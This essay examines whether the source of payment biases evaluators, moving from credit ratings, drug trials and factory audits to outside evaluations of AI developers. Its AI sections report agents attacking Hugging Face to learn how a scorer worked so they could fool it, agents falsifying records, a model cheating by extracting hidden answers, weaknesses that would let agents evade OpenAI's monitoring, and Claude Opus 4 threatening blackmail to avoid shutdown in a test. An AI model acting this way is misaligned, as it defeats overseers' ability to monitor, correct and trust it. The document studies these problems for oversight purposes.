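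*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the economy can't explain this, because it would have affected Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

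The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to S&P moving one bond in five up by a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut a bond's interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. Ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. Another change at S&P in 1974 could explain the rise only if it also favored just those bonds. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the new source of payment raised the ratings.

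Higher ratings may, however, be more accurate. S&P may have been too pessimistic before 1974, and an issuer that pays an agency may also show it private information. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, tested this by comparing ratings with what later happened to the companies. The more optimistic ratings from agencies paid by issuers predicted higher future profits. Compared with agencies paid by investors, these agencies also became better at predicting defaults and predicted them sooner. Bonsall therefore interprets the rise in ratings that Jiang and colleagues found as a sign of better information.

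Both studies could be right. Payment could have given S&P better information about most companies and also made it too generous to its most valuable clients. Neither study's headline result shows whether the bonds whose ratings rose went on to default more often than their new ratings implied, which we would need to know to find out.

Evidence from later years points more towards leniency. Duflo and colleagues describe Griffin and Tang's study of one agency's ratings of complex packages of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, and the gap in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

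Scholl blames the same incentive for the ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that didn't get the top rating could take its business to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused to give the top rating would have lost business immediately, while any penalty for an inflated rating was years away.

Both of the effects on which Jiang and Bonsall disagree are present in AI evaluation. A contract with Calder might give an evaluator access to Tern's weights and training records, which could improve its findings more than the fee biased them. But leniency would be harder to detect than in credit ratings, where investors can eventually compare thousands of ratings with actual defaults. An AI evaluator might publish a dozen judgements about rare and serious accidents, and even if it were consistently lenient, it might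 never be proved wrong because none of those accidents happened before the models became obsolete.

### Drug companies and the studies they pay for

Drug research offers far more data. A company that pays for a trial of its own drug is in much the same position as a developer that pays for an evaluation of its own model. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed studies that compared company-funded research on drugs and medical devices with other research. The review, published by Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, combined 75 papers. Those papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The 2017 version is still Cochrane's current one, and its search for evidence ended in February 2015.

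Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to find that the sponsor's product worked. If 50 of 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, we would expect about 64 of 100 company-funded ones to do so. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the flaws that standard checks are designed to detect, such as improper assignment of patients, could not explain the difference.

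The difference could have causes other than money. Companies might mainly fund trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work, while public funders take on more doubtful ones. Company-funded trials would then have more favourable results even if every researcher was honest. Companies could also influence the results without altering any data, by comparing their drug with a weak alternative or leaving disappointing trials unpublished. The comparison of 8,000 trials can't distinguish between these explanations, because sponsors weren't assigned at random.

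The same review also found that the conclusions of company-funded studies agreed with their results 0.83 times as often as those of other studies did. This is harder to explain by the quality of the drugs, because a promising drug should produce good results but gives researchers no reason to write a conclusion that goes beyond them. Only six papers provided this comparison, and the true difference could be very small.

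More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 highly cited trials in which companies had tested their own products. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by companies and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Mixed funding still includes company money, so this comparison is weak evidence about fully independent research. Favourable results might also attract more citations, which would make them more common in this sample.

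These findings apply to AI mainly as a reason for care about who designs the test. A drug trial usually has a written plan and a measurable outcome, such as whether patients survive, yet funding still predicts the result. An evaluation of Tern leaves more to the testers' judgement, and if Calder's money influences their choices, the results may be accurate but leave out the danger.

### Researchers who read the same evidence differently

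Reviews of passive smoking research come closer to isolating judgement, because the reviewers could all read the same published studies. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 such reviews in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). Overall, 37% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. The figure was 94% (29 of 31) among reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry and 13% (10 of 75) among the rest.

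Barnes and Bero found that none of the other factors they checked, which were a review's quality, topic, year and publication in a peer-reviewed journal, accounted for the difference. The odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were about 88 times higher for authors with industry ties. The small numbers make that figure very imprecise, but even the low end of its range is about 16.

The tobacco industry's money may have changed what these authors believed, or the industry may have looked for authors who already doubted the danger. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call the second process "industrial selection". A company funds researchers whose views and methods suit it and does not interfere with their work. The money helps those researchers publish and win promotion, so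 their views become more prominent without anyone changing their mind.

The same thing could happen in AI evaluation without any pressure on the evaluators. Suppose ten firms are qualified to test Tern. All ten would find that it breaks into 24% of the test networks, but five would call this a moderate risk and five a high one. Calder reads their past reports and hires one of the first five. That firm writes the same report it would have written for any other client. The public sees an honest report of a moderate risk and never learns that half the field would have disagreed. A rule against interfering with the evaluator would not help, but assigning evaluators at random would, because Calder could no longer choose.

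Unsettled standards make this kind of selection easier. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from research on Meta's platforms. When Meta's researchers studied benefits to users' well-being, they counted results as statistically significant if the p-value was below 0.1. Collaborations that looked for harmful effects on the 2020 US election used a stricter threshold and corrected for the number of comparisons they made. One result, a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, had a corrected p-value of 0.076. It was not significant under the stricter threshold but would have been under the 0.1 threshold.

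Statisticians can defend both choices, and a correction is good practice when researchers make many comparisons, so the example doesn't prove that anyone set out to hide a harm. But if a field has no agreed threshold, a company can get the answer it prefers by supporting researchers whose usual methods produce it. AI evaluators have few agreed thresholds, so their methods may differ at least as much.

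### Factory audits paid for by suppliers or buyers

Large brands often send auditors to check working conditions in their suppliers' factories. Sometimes the brand pays for the audit, and sometimes the factory does. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid.

This study is closer to the AI case than a drug trial is, because the auditors were checking a company's practices against a code of conduct. But the researchers did not assign who paid for each audit, so factories that paid for their own might really have had fewer violations than those whose customers paid. The study also had no one to go back and count the violations, as the engineering colleges could in Gujarat.

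Payment was one of several factors that mattered. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before, when their teams had less experience or training, and when the teams were all male. An independent but poorly trained team could therefore miss more violations than an experienced team with a conflict of interest. Short and colleagues' results support changing who pays, but they also suggest that spending on training could improve audits.

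Brands pay for audits of suppliers partly because a scandal at a supplier can damage their own reputation. A large customer of Calder's, such as a bank that plans to use Tern in its software, could likewise commission an audit before it signs a contract. The bank would want to know about faults that affect its business, but it might care much less whether Tern could help someone attack a hospital. An audit paid for by a customer would therefore not necessarily cover the most serious public risks.

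### Assigning auditors when there are few clients

Under some recent proposals, governments would license independent verification organisations, private bodies that check AI systems, and developers would choose among them. Supporters expect these bodies to compete by inventing better tests. Scholl objects that they would compete on speed and price instead, as the rating agencies competed on leniency. Scholl considers assigning them to developers at random as a remedy, but notes that they would then have no customers to compete for and would lose the incentive to invent better tests.

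The Gujarat trial suggests a partial answer. Its auditors could not compete for plants, but in the second year they could earn more by being accurate. A public body could similarly give more work to AI evaluators whose results hold up when another team repeats the tests. This would reward better testing without letting developers choose their evaluators, but it would require a way to measure accuracy, which nobody yet has for many AI risks. An evaluator that warned of a danger might look inaccurate only because the second team had less time.

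The small number of developers makes the problem harder. Gujarat had 473 plants in the sample and between 34 and 42 audit firms each year, so no single plant mattered much to a firm's income. If there were five frontier developers and an evaluator earned a third of its revenue from Calder, losing Calder under the company-pays model could put the evaluator out of business. The other four might also avoid an evaluator with a reputation for harsh reports. The evaluator's chance of losing future work could then be well above the 50% in the calculation, and the loss would be larger.

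Assignment would remove that threat only if it covered most of the evaluator's work and the evaluator sold Calder nothing else. A developer that joined the scheme voluntarily could also leave after a bad result.

Duflo and colleagues suggest that it may be better to assign an auditor for more than a year when understanding the client requires heavy spending. An evaluator might need months to learn Calder's internal systems, so choosing one at random for every model would waste much of that effort. A three-year term would let the evaluator apply what it had learned to several models, but it would also give its staff three years to become friendly with Calder's. If only two or three evaluators had the necessary skills, Calder would soon know all of them, and choosing among them at random would do little to prevent such friendships.

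## Do outside evaluators find AI risks that the companies miss or leave out?

Outside evaluators report risks that developers leave out of their own reports. In 2026, two of them also found weaknesses in an OpenAI safety system, and the company then said it had fixed them. It is harder to tell whether outsiders find more because they are independent, since they also study different subjects from developers, have different access, and have their own reasons for choosing what to publish.

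### What developers leave out when they release a model

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares evaluations by AI developers and outsiders. It covers 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 sources that appeared later, such as academic papers and public leaderboards. Outsiders wrote 211 of the later sources and developers wrote 17. In the other 20, a developer tested both its own model and other developers' models.

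The study covers seven subjects: biased or stereotyped output, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each subject. On bias, a report scored 0 if it contained no evaluation, 1 if it only claimed to check for bias, 2 if it gave a result on a named test without much explanation of how the developer ran it, and 3 if it gave enough detail for readers to understand the result.

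Developers scored 0.77 on average, and outsiders scored 2.64. Outsiders scored higher in all seven subjects. In the study's statistical model, their odds of a higher score were about 9 to 106 times those of developers, depending on the subject.

The study's selection of sources probably explains part of this gap. It included developers' reports even if they didn't discuss bias, but it found outside papers by searching for evaluations of each subject, so outsiders who had tested nothing could not enter the sample and lower the average. A developer's report also has to describe a whole model, while a paper about bias can spend twenty pages on that subject. The study is good evidence that outsiders publish detailed results on subjects where developers publish little, but it doesn't show that an outsider who had to write the developer's report would have scored 2.64.

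The scores also measure how much a report discloses, not how good the test was. If Calder, the invented developer, ran an excellent privacy test on its model Tern but kept the results to itself, it would score 0, while an outsider who fully described a badly designed privacy test would score 3.

Commercial motives don't seem to fully explain the developers' silence either. In the reports published at release, nonprofit developers averaged 0.56, the same as companies, and government developers averaged only 0.36. One interviewee suggested that nonprofits evaluate less widely because they have fewer resources.

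Developers reported least on data and moderation work, which only 15 of their 186 reports covered at all. Outsiders rarely covered it either, because they would need the developer to tell them how many people had labelled the data, and in which countries. Energy use is similarly hard for outsiders to estimate. One interviewee said that some computing providers would not even give a data centre's postcode, though the location affects the estimate. Outsiders are therefore better able to fill gaps that anyone can investigate by using the model than gaps where only the developer has the facts.

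Some developers' reports have become less detailed over time. The average score for environmental costs was 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022, but 0.18 for the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025. Bias scores fell from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter. A changing mix of developers could produce these swings, especially with so few models in the early quarters, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta, for example, reported its bias tests in detail for Llama 1 and Llama 2 but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study, a change that is hard to attribute to a lack of expertise.

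The researchers also interviewed ten people from for-profit and nonprofit developers. On environmental costs, one said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business results, or satisfy a regulator, and that developers downplay bias in the current political climate. Others gave more innocent reasons, such as a lack of staff or good tests. Ten anonymous interviews can't show how common each reason is, but people seldom invent unflattering motives for their own industry, so the admissions deserve some weight.

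The study discloses its own conflicts of interest. Some members of the research coalition behind it, including coauthors, had contributed to models or evaluations that it scored. The researchers applied the same procedure to every report.

The study leaves out reports by METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI because those evaluators mostly work on other dangers, such as the misuse of biology. The evidence on the risks that worry them most comes from a few individual cases.

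### A three-week pilot inside OpenAI

OpenAI has an internal system that monitors its AI agents for signs that they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue something their developers did not intend. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe their pilot test of this system, which ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, each supplied one of the two researchers.

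The external evaluators had unusually deep access. They could read OpenAI's internal code and documentation and the monitor's instructions and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They worked on company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

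The researchers found several new weaknesses that AI agents could, in principle, have used to avoid monitoring or get around security restrictions. They also estimated that the system could monitor only 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or models at least as strong, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. The remaining 6% to 25% would therefore go unmonitored even if the system worked perfectly.

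OpenAI's staff had probably missed at least some of these weaknesses. The company said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, and that the findings had helped it strengthen those safeguards. If it had already known about a serious weakness, it would have had good reason to fix it before the outsiders arrived. But OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system during the pilot, and the researchers assessed only the version that existed on or before 21 July, so the company might have found some of the weaknesses itself a few weeks later.

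Even if OpenAI would not have found these weaknesses itself, the pilot can't show that independence made the difference. Two capable outsiders spent three weeks trying to defeat a system that others had built. Two OpenAI employees from another team might have found the same weaknesses with the same time and instructions, in which case the outsiders' main advantage may have been that someone had asked them to look.

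OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose what the company had removed. When METR assessed agents inside four companies earlier in 2026, it stated that, except where noted, nobody had removed anything important to its conclusions. The pilot's summary has no similar assurance, so readers cannot tell whether the most worrying finding is missing.

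METR and Redwood acknowledged these limits. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, they said the pilot was not meant to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public, and they expect future evaluations to reveal more. They also said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes, so anyone who wants to know whether the monitor now works has to rely on OpenAI's word, which an outside evaluation should make unnecessary.

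### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

During the pilot, another group from METR and Redwood began investigating how OpenAI's agents had come to attack Hugging Face. Their public report is far longer than the pilot's summary and explains how they reached their conclusions.

OpenAI published its own technical report on the incident at the same time, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), so readers had two accounts to compare. The accounts were not entirely separate. METR says that its investigation partly informed OpenAI's report, but that it did not see the report before publication or check OpenAI's claims. A figure that appears in both reports may have been copied from one to the other.

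The outside evaluators added their own findings to what the company told them. They estimated how many agents took part and worked out what the agents were trying to do. The agents' hacking test had an automatic scorer, and many of the agents had a task that was impossible to complete as instructed. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. It also found that about 7% of the agents' records contained entries the agents had falsified, although every case it saw was small.

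METR found the falsified entries only because the investigation ran longer than planned. The researchers arrived on 29 July for a two-day visit. OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning, and then about 200 more. The company had chosen these by searching for signs of the break-in, so the researchers needed to know how much of the attack they were missing.

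They tested this with 100 random messages from a message board that the agents had used to communicate. Fifteen were about Hugging Face. The researchers could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts, and OpenAI traced six with a more detailed search. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

METR had already warned in its second draft that it could be missing important events. OpenAI invited the researchers back for a third visit and gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search much like one they had proposed. The researchers sampled another 100 messages at random, and this time they traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more to a likely author. They also discovered the falsified entries on this visit. If the investigation had ended after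 two days, METR might have published a confident account based on less than a third of the evidence, or an honest one with very limited conclusions.

OpenAI deserves some of the credit for this. It had turned down an earlier request for broader data because gathering it would take too long, but it later checked the researchers' estimate and supplied most of what they needed. The researchers asked whether the records were complete and wrote in a draft that they were not. We can't know whether OpenAI's own investigators would have asked this.

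METR's report admits several limits:

- OpenAI set the dates that the investigation would cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. They excluded the agents' earlier use of similar message boards in training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of the company's safeguards and response.
- About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that METR could not run. OpenAI said it had locked the model away from its own researchers too.
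- The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, did most of the analysis. It made mistakes, and it often accepted an agent's view of its own behaviour without question. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled it.
- As in its assessment of the four companies, METR's wish to stay on good terms with developers affected its judgement calls. Here it also worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future.

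According to The Decoder, METR believes that a thorough investigation of such an incident requires investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, see complete records or recreate the circumstances, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators had nearly complete records and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. However, they could not experiment on the main model, and the agreed questions did not include how its behaviour had arisen in training. The report therefore gives stronger evidence about what the agents did than about why they did it, and we cannot determine from it whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack.

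### Other reasons why outsiders reach different conclusions

If a developer and a government body such as UK AISI had both published an answer to the same question about the same model, comparing their answers could avoid one problem with this evidence, because neither could look better just by choosing an easier subject. But a difference between their answers still wouldn't prove that either was biased.

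Suppose an AI company, Calder, reports that its model Tern broke into 12 of 50 simulated hospital networks, and a government institute reports that Tern broke into 20 of 50 similar ones. The institute may have switched off Tern's filter against hacking requests, given it more time, or counted break-ins that needed a hint. The gap could also be luck. If both teams ran exactly the same test and Tern's true success rate was 32%, their totals would differ by eight or more about one time in ten. A reader would have to rule out these explanations before blaming the gap on Calder's wish to sell Tern.

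METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol using two versions of the model, access to its written reasoning, and OpenAI's guide to setting up the software through which it works. METR wanted to measure how long a software task the model could handle, but warned that the result depended heavily on how it chose to analyse the data. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve the published account. If METR's figure had differed from one of OpenAI's, a reader would have struggled to tell whether the method, the access or the approval process was the cause.

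Outsiders may also benefit from a frightening result. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a dispute over tests that put a model in an invented situation to see whether it will secretly misbehave. In July 2025, UK AISI criticised many of these tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. It also complained that people often overstated what the results showed.

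The best-known example comes from a developer, Anthropic, which gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Most of the news coverage didn't stress that the researchers had been trying to produce blackmail and had kept closing off the model's other options until they got it. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, said that "it felt important to educate people on what the risks look like". The study can serve that purpose because it shows what a model may do under pressure, but it doesn't measure how often a model would attempt blackmail in ordinary use.

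In this case, a company published the alarming result and a government evaluator urged caution, so we cannot assume that companies always play down risks or that outsiders always exaggerate them. Séb Krier may be right that most papers of this kind skip basic scientific rigour, but he works for Google DeepMind, which would benefit if people took such tests less seriously.

A finding is less likely to be exaggerated if it survives a check by someone who would prefer it to be false. The OpenAI pilot does fairly well by this standard. OpenAI had every reason to dispute false findings, but it said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The Hugging Face investigation has some similar support, because OpenAI repeated METR's test of the transcripts and confirmed that most of the activity was missing. Another team could reproduce the blackmail result exactly, however,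 and still disagree about what it means for ordinary users.

Selective publication can distort the evidence even when every published finding is true. If ten outside teams test Tern for bias and only the two that find a problem write papers, the literature will make it look as if outsiders nearly always find problems. Calder might run ten tests of its own and publish the eight with good results. The outside papers would then look much more critical than Calder's report, even though both groups got similar results.

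### An experiment that would change only the funding

None of these cases isolates the effect of an evaluator's funding. Reuel and colleagues compared reports by who wrote them, but the writers differed in subject, access and aims as well as funding. In the pilot and the Hugging Face investigation, no company-paid team did the same job for comparison. The Gujarat trial assigned auditors at random, but it concerned pollution rather than AI and changed several things at once.

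A suitable experiment would need a model whose faults the organisers already knew. They could take a model that anyone may download, so that no developer could refuse permission, and make three versions of it. Each version would have ten hidden faults, such as a filter that fails in certain languages. A company that planned to sell a product based on the model would have a real interest in a favourable report.

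Each team of evaluators would test all three versions, with the same access, time and fee. The organisers would randomly decide the order and match each version to one of three arrangements:

- A public fund pays the team, and a lottery decides who gets the next job.
- The company pays the team, and a lottery decides who gets the next job.
- The company pays the team and decides whether to hire it again.

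If teams reported fewer faults when the company paid them, even though a lottery assigned the next job, the source of the money would itself be affecting their reports. If they reported fewer faults only when the company could choose whom to rehire, the problem would be the hope of future work. The difference matters for policy because a pooled levy would solve only the first problem if companies could still choose their evaluators.

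The organisers should also keep a record of each team's work, because the published reports alone could not separate three kinds of bias. A team might miss a fault because it searched less carefully, find the fault but leave it out of the report, or report it as minor.

The experiment could also test for exaggeration. Each version could include a few harmless oddities that look suspicious at first, such as an unusual reply. In a fourth arrangement, a donor known to worry about AI would pay the team. If teams working for that donor reported more of these oddities as dangers than other teams did, the donor's money would be biasing them towards alarm.

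The main difficulty would be finding enough teams. Suppose teams report seven of the ten faults on average when the public fund pays, and the organisers want to detect a fall to six. With different teams under each arrangement, and a standard deviation of two faults between teams, they would need about 63 teams per arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. Testing the same teams under every arrangement would remove most of the variation in skill from the comparison. If the change in a team's score between arrangements had a standard deviation of 1.5 faults, about 20 teams would be enough. There may be fewer organisations than that able to test the most advanced models, but one organisation could supply several small teams.

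A cheaper experiment would be to give a few hundred individual evaluators the same test results, tell a random half that the developer was their client, and ask everyone to rate the risk. This would show whether the client's identity affects judgement, but not whether it affects how hard people look for faults. It also wouldn't measure the influence of hoping for future work, because the client would be imaginary.

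Evaluators in the larger experiment might take more care than usual, whoever paid them, if they knew someone was recording their work. A few weeks of testing also could not reproduce a relationship in which one developer had supplied a third of an evaluator's income for five years. So even if the experiment found no effect, company money might still bias evaluators in long relationships. A clear effect would be more informative, because it would have appeared even though the evaluators had much less to lose.

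## What can an AI company control even when it pays the evaluator nothing?

A company that pays an evaluator nothing still owns the model, the records and the building. It can choose the evaluator, the subject and the dates, and decide what the evaluator sees, which employees it interviews and what it publishes. The company also decides whether to invite the evaluator back. OpenAI kept most of these powers in the agreements it announced with four outside evaluators in November 2026, although its chief executive had promised two months earlier to give evaluators the kind of access employees have.

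### How a company can shape a free evaluation

Suppose Calder, the invented developer, invites Fenwick, the invented nonprofit funded by donations, to examine its model Tern. Calder's choice of evaluator is important, because it could have invited a stricter one. It may also want to approve the people Fenwick sends. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds, but if Calder cited security to reject the one member of Fenwick's team who had embarrassed it before, Fenwick would struggle to prove that this was an excuse.

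Calder and Fenwick then have to agree on a subject. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the company's work with independent labs as open-ended, because outside teams apply their own methods to a particular capability or risk. For GPT-5, the subjects included deception, offensive hacking and working alone for long periods. An evaluator with this freedom can choose its methods, but not necessarily its subject. If Calder invites Fenwick to study hacking, Fenwick may never discover that Tern deceives its users.

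An AI company can control how long an evaluator spends on site, which limits how far the evaluator can follow a surprising result. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's further invitations extended the time on site to six days, according to Mother Jones, and without the last invitation the investigators would have missed the falsified records.

Without enough access, an evaluator may be unable to tell a safe model from one trained for the test. If Tern always lets Fenwick switch it off, it may be safe, or Calder may have trained it on very similar tests. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research argues that only material such as training data and evaluation logs can settle this. Interviews help too, because an engineer can mention logs that Fenwick didn't know to ask for.

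Calder may also want the right to approve the report, though this doesn't always keep bad news out. METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval, yet it included the finding that METR had detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. OpenAI allowed this finding, but readers can't know whether it objected to anything else.

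An evaluator's hope of being invited back can affect all of this work. Transluce's pilot with OpenAI starts in early December and lasts six weeks. They intend to follow it in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce may therefore be negotiating for better access while it writes its report on OpenAI.

These limits can matter even when each one is mild. Suppose Tern has 20 serious faults. The agreed subject covers 70% of them, Fenwick has the time and access to find 70% of those, and Calder lets Fenwick publish 70% of what it finds. The public would hear about seven of the 20 (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 20). Fenwick took no money and wrote nothing false, and Calder could defend each limit as reasonable.

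### From the September pledges to the November agreements

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the access of an employee. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge of "employee-like access". Details of the Hugging Face attack had recently become public, and both companies were under pressure to show that outsiders were monitoring them.

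Ten days later, OpenAI published a document asking outside assessors to examine its safety cases, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A safety case is a structured argument that a company is managing the risks of some activity adequately, and it has to state its assumptions and any remaining risks. Assessors would check whether the evidence supported the argument, whether staff had followed its conditions, and whether training rewarded deception. OpenAI wrote that assessors should be able to "reach their own conclusions". It also wanted developers to have time to fix problems before publication and to be able to request redactions.

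Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model could also do damage inside the company before release, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor. Some risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and an evaluator who only sends questions to Tern cannot find out whether Calder monitors every internal copy of it.

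At the end of September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord commits them to less than Altman had promised, because a company can let an outsider assess its safety controls without treating the outsider like an employee. OpenAI later said its November agreements supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the company did not mention Altman's pledge, and he suspects it was retreating to the weaker promise. He thinks the new agreements plausibly satisfy the accord.

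Between the pledge and the agreements, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident. The three later said they worried that OpenAI was backing away from its promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). When the agreements appeared, Korbak called Altman's pledge "just an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI responded to critics of the programme by saying that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

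Boise State Public Radio does not report a reason from OpenAI for the dismissals, which may have had nothing to do with evaluators. They could still make evaluation harder, because an engineer who believes Korbak lost his job for helping outsiders will be careful about what she tells them, even if that wasn't the reason.

### What OpenAI agreed with each evaluator

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes each project and sets out the programme's general protocols on attestation (OpenAI's formal confirmation of something an employee said), conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Apollo described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in posts that Mowshowitz quotes. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six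 Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives more detail on Apollo's access.

In the table, "protocol" means that OpenAI's general protocols cover the subject. The contract may still have a term on a subject marked "not reported".

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Length** | Four months | Not reported | Six weeks | Not reported |
| **Subject** | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, agreed in outline | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
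| **Access** | Relevant code, data, training results and unfinished versions of models, for agreed claims, models and periods | Versions of the model saved during the run, records of its behaviour, and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| **Interviews** | Only staff whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo may suggest names | Not reported | Not in Transluce's announcement | Not reported |
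| **Redaction** | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Confidential information |
| **Attestation** | Required before Apollo publishes what staff told it, unless it can establish the point independently | Protocol | Protocol; not in Transluce's announcement | Protocol |
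| **Conflict disclosure** | Protocol | Protocol | Protocol; OpenAI also screens Transluce's staff for conflicts | Protocol |
| **Cooling-off period** | Protocol | Protocol | Protocol; not in Transluce's announcement | Protocol |
| **Payment** | Not reported | METR's policy is to accept no funding from AI companies | None; OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace | Not reported |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be the most important restriction in the table. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of such a model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an internal-only model during its pilot, it could tell OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings and can press for changes, but customers and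 outside researchers wouldn't know about the problem.

Apollo's attestation rule can also keep a true finding out of a report. Suppose a Calder engineer tells Fenwick that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend. If Calder won't confirm this and Fenwick can't find the log, the public learns only that Calder declined to attest to something. The rule is sensible in that employees may be mistaken about what other teams did. But Calder could protect itself with a looser rule that lets Fenwick publish the remark as one employee's unconfirmed account, with the company's reply beside it, as a newspaper would.

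Staff outside the authorised group will find it hard to warn Apollo in confidence. Boise State Public Radio reports that if one of them approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to complain about her manager would first have to identify herself to the company. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't yet approved and request formal statements about things they learn informally. Although both procedures help an evaluator who already knows what to ask, they do little for an employee who is afraid to speak.

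METR has the most freedom within its subject. It can set its own priorities within the training run and revise its searches and experiments as it learns more. But according to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. In its proposal, METR said outside experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

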